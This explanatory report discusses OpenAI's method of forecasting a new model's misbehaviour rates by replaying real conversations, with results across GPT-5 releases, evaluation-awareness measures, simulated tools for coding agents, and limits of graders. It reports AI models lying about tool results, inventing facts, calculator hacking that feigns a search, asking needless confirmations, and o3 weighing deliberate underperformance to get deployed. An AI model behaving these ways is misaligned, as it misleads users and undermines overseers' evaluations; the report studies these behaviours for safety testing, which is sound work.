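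The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user to depend on the model. The other nine include inventing facts and lying about the results of a tool.

### Did misbehaviour rise or fall?

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. To make it, the team replayed conversations with both the old and the new model and compared the simulated rates. Any error that affects both replays equally cancels out in this comparison. For harassment, the simulated rate rose from 27.5 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 to 38.6 for GPT-5.1, while the real rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4. The simulation correctly predicted an increase, but its estimate for GPT-5.1 was little more than half the real rate.

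OpenAI already had a test for this purpose, Challenging Prompts, made up of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine of the 20 categories, giving 27 comparisons over three releases.

| Change in the real rate | Comparisons | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

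Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right about 84% of the changes by a factor of at least 1.5. Concentrating on large changes is reasonable because small ones are hard to predict and matter less, but nobody knows which changes are large until after the release.

The comparison is also small. The 38-point difference comes from five cases, three of them about extremist content. Challenging Prompts found no extremist replies from any model, so it predicted no change in all three, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without these cases, the simulation was right in nine of the remaining ten and Challenging Prompts in seven. The extremism result still shows a weakness of a fixed set of prompts, which cannot show which model is better once every model passes.

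### How accurate were the rates?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and real rates of behaviour across 20 categories and three releases. The median error is a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurs ten times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

The high correlation is limited evidence that the simulation forecasts accurately. Some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will correlate well with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, compared with 0.87 for using the rates measured for GPT-5.2 as the forecast.

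A better test is therefore whether the simulation beats the assumption that nothing will change. Here are six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
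| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation forecast the first three better than the old rates did, and the last three worse. It was better in 11 of the 20 categories. The team had planned to judge the forecasts by their average log score, which measures how improbable each forecast made the real counts. On this measure the simulation was slightly worse than the old rates, and the planned test gave no evidence that it was better (p = 0.66). The simulation would have had the better average if the invented-facts category had been left out.

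The simulation's forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Developers cannot know before release which categories will change this much, but they can see how far each forecast is from the current rate. Five forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's rate by more than a factor of two. In three of these, the real rate moved in the predicted direction. In the other two, inventing facts and calculator hacking, the simulation predicted a large fall and the rate rose, so a large predicted improvement is not yet reliable evidence of a real one.

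The worst forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Its real rate was 21 times the forecast. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that the team knew of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. The team later found it by auditing simulated GPT-5.1 replies, so the method could have revealed the problem before release. However, this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. The audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. If the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times, a new kind of misbehaviour is unlikely to occur in more than about one in 35,000 replies.

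The simulation also forecast rates better than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, but this comparison is weak because the team converted the prompt results into rates using a two-parameter line fitted to only three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 passed every prompt and the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

OpenAI pre-registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts, meaning that the team published them before seeing the results, but not all of them were made before the release. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. It later corrected two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before the release, did not clearly beat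 the existing test, Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). The p-value for the simulation's advantage was 0.006 for the April forecasts and 0.047 after the corrections. Williams and colleagues say that the last result should not count as confirmation.

### Replay errors and changes in traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from real use, for instance if a search tool returns different results. It can also be wrong because people ask the new model for different things. After a release, the team can separate these two causes by also replaying the new model on conversations that users have had with it.

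In an invented example, a behaviour occurs in 20 of every 100,000 real GPT-5.4 replies. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations gives a rate of 10 per 100,000. The model and the conversations are the same as in real use, so the factor of two must come from the replay or from chance. Replaying GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations, as in the original forecast, gives 15. Only the conversations differ between the two replays, so the change from 10 to 15 comes from them. The two errors partly cancelled, so the forecast was off by a factor of only 1.33.

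For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the replay. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software generating the replies differed from the software in ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a replay more easily than they can predict what users will ask. Accurate forecasts for a later model, made with the corrected software, would be more convincing. Developers can also look for replay errors without waiting for a release, by replaying the current model on its own conversations.

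Traffic also drifts while a model is in use. Measured rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during these periods. The team sampled conversations from a long period and now thinks that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

### Evaluation awareness

Test results can also be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently. Bengio and colleagues report that evaluation awareness has become more common, and reproduce a passage in which OpenAI's o3 model considers whether to do badly on purpose so that OpenAI will deploy it.

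Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it whether each came from a test or real use. Second, a monitor checked the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Third, another monitor looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how people oversee or score the model. The ordinary tests included SWE-bench, a mathematics competition and tests designed to tempt the model into deception or cheating.

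| Measure | Ordinary tests | Real conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classified as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.20–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The rates for replayed conversations were all within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. The copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the person was usually trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

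A model that recognises a competition problem may still solve it in the usual way, so a rate near 100% does not mean that a model behaves differently in every test. The copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to produce a file called `solution.py`. The other two measures are more worrying because they concern what the model considered while deciding how to act, but they can miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

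The replays in this experiment were also the easiest kind, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model might notice that it did not write the earlier replies. The GPT-5.4 forecasts suggest this made little difference. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, its reasoning mentioned a test in 2.7 of 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

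A coding agent may call hundreds of tools while working on one request. It reads and edits files, runs programs and contacts other computers, and each result affects what it does next. Replaying its work requires all these tools to respond as they did originally. Giving the new model access to the live systems instead would be dangerous, because it could delete data or leak secrets during a test meant to check for that behavior. In 2026, agents under test reached real outside systems.

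Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with a coding agent based on GPT-5.4, and replayed them with GPT-5.5. The model that simulated the tools could consult four things:

- the original session, so that it could repeat the real response when the new agent made the same call;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no outside connection;
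- a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions;
- network services that it could read but not change.

The original session also shows which tools failed. Unexpected failures often lead agents to misbehave, so a simulator that made every tool work would remove those situations from the test.

To measure realism, the team showed another model a real session and a simulated one with the same beginning, and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these four kinds of help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four. If the sessions were indistinguishable, it would choose the simulated one half the time.

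A result near 50% shows only that this discriminator could not distinguish the sessions. GPT-5.4 served as both simulator and discriminator, so the discriminator may have missed the kinds of mistakes the simulator made. A session can also look realistic but contain an important error. For example, if the simulator reports that a missing file exists, the agent never has to decide what to do without it.

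The team therefore also compared rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that when the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, the rates were close to the real ones, with differences just about within the margin of error. This is better evidence than the discriminator's choices, but it tests the simulator on the model whose original sessions it could copy. Those sessions help less when a new model takes a different approach. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but they don't compare these forecasts with its behaviour in use.

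### Public conversations

Only a developer has access to its users' private conversations. To find out whether outside researchers could use the method, the team repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their conversations. The team replayed 100,000 of these with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

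Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This makes them useful for a rough ranking but too unreliable for a decision about any one behaviour.

Outside researchers also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which the graders used to detect deception. Without it, the average error for such categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although this could be due to chance. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than others, because its conversations come from ChatGPT users.

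Outsiders can replay WildChat with a new model, but they face a larger obstacle in checking the forecasts, because only the developer can measure how often the model misbehaves in use. All the comparisons here come from OpenAI, which designed the method, ran it and measured the results. The results are more credible because OpenAI published the failed test and its own corrections. OpenAI says it has already used the simulations to find blind spots in its other tests and to inform deployment decisions.

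### Grader errors, user reactions and rare failures

The same graders produce both the forecast and the "real" rate. If they miss half of all invented facts in each, the forecast can look perfect even though both rates are half what they should be. Graders can also overstate the rates of rare behaviours. Suppose five in 100,000 replies contain extremist content, and the grader finds them all but also wrongly flags one in 20,000 harmless replies. It then reports ten cases per 100,000, half of them false. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier reports, but some of these graders depend on the model's reasoning. If future models' reasoning reveals less, the graders will miss more deception both before and after release.

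Each replay ends after one reply, so it does not show how a user would respond to the new model. A user might challenge an invented fact, or might believe it and ask for more. The tests that ran steering networks on recorded drives had the same limitation. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments. The comparison of old and new conversations is also somewhat reassuring. GPT-5.4's own conversations include users' reactions to its earlier replies, and replaying them instead of GPT-5.2's conversations changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. But these models were fairly similar, and a model with new abilities could lead people to use it in ways that no earlier conversation shows.

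Very rare failures will usually not appear in the sample. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, and by the zero-failure bound, a million replays without a failure show only that its rate is below about three in a million. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. Sampling more of the conversations that seem likely to cause trouble, and correcting for this afterwards, could lower that limit, but it would not help with a failure that depends on a tool the previous model did not have. OpenAI therefore continues to use difficult prompts and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model fail.

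In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue for continuous auditing to address problems that appear only after release. Such auditing would estimate how often a deployed system breaks stated limits on safety or fairness, and how uncertain that estimate is. OpenAI's post-release check does part of this for 20 behaviours. For GPT-5.4, the check covered two weeks, starting a week after release, so it could not detect later changes in how people used the model.
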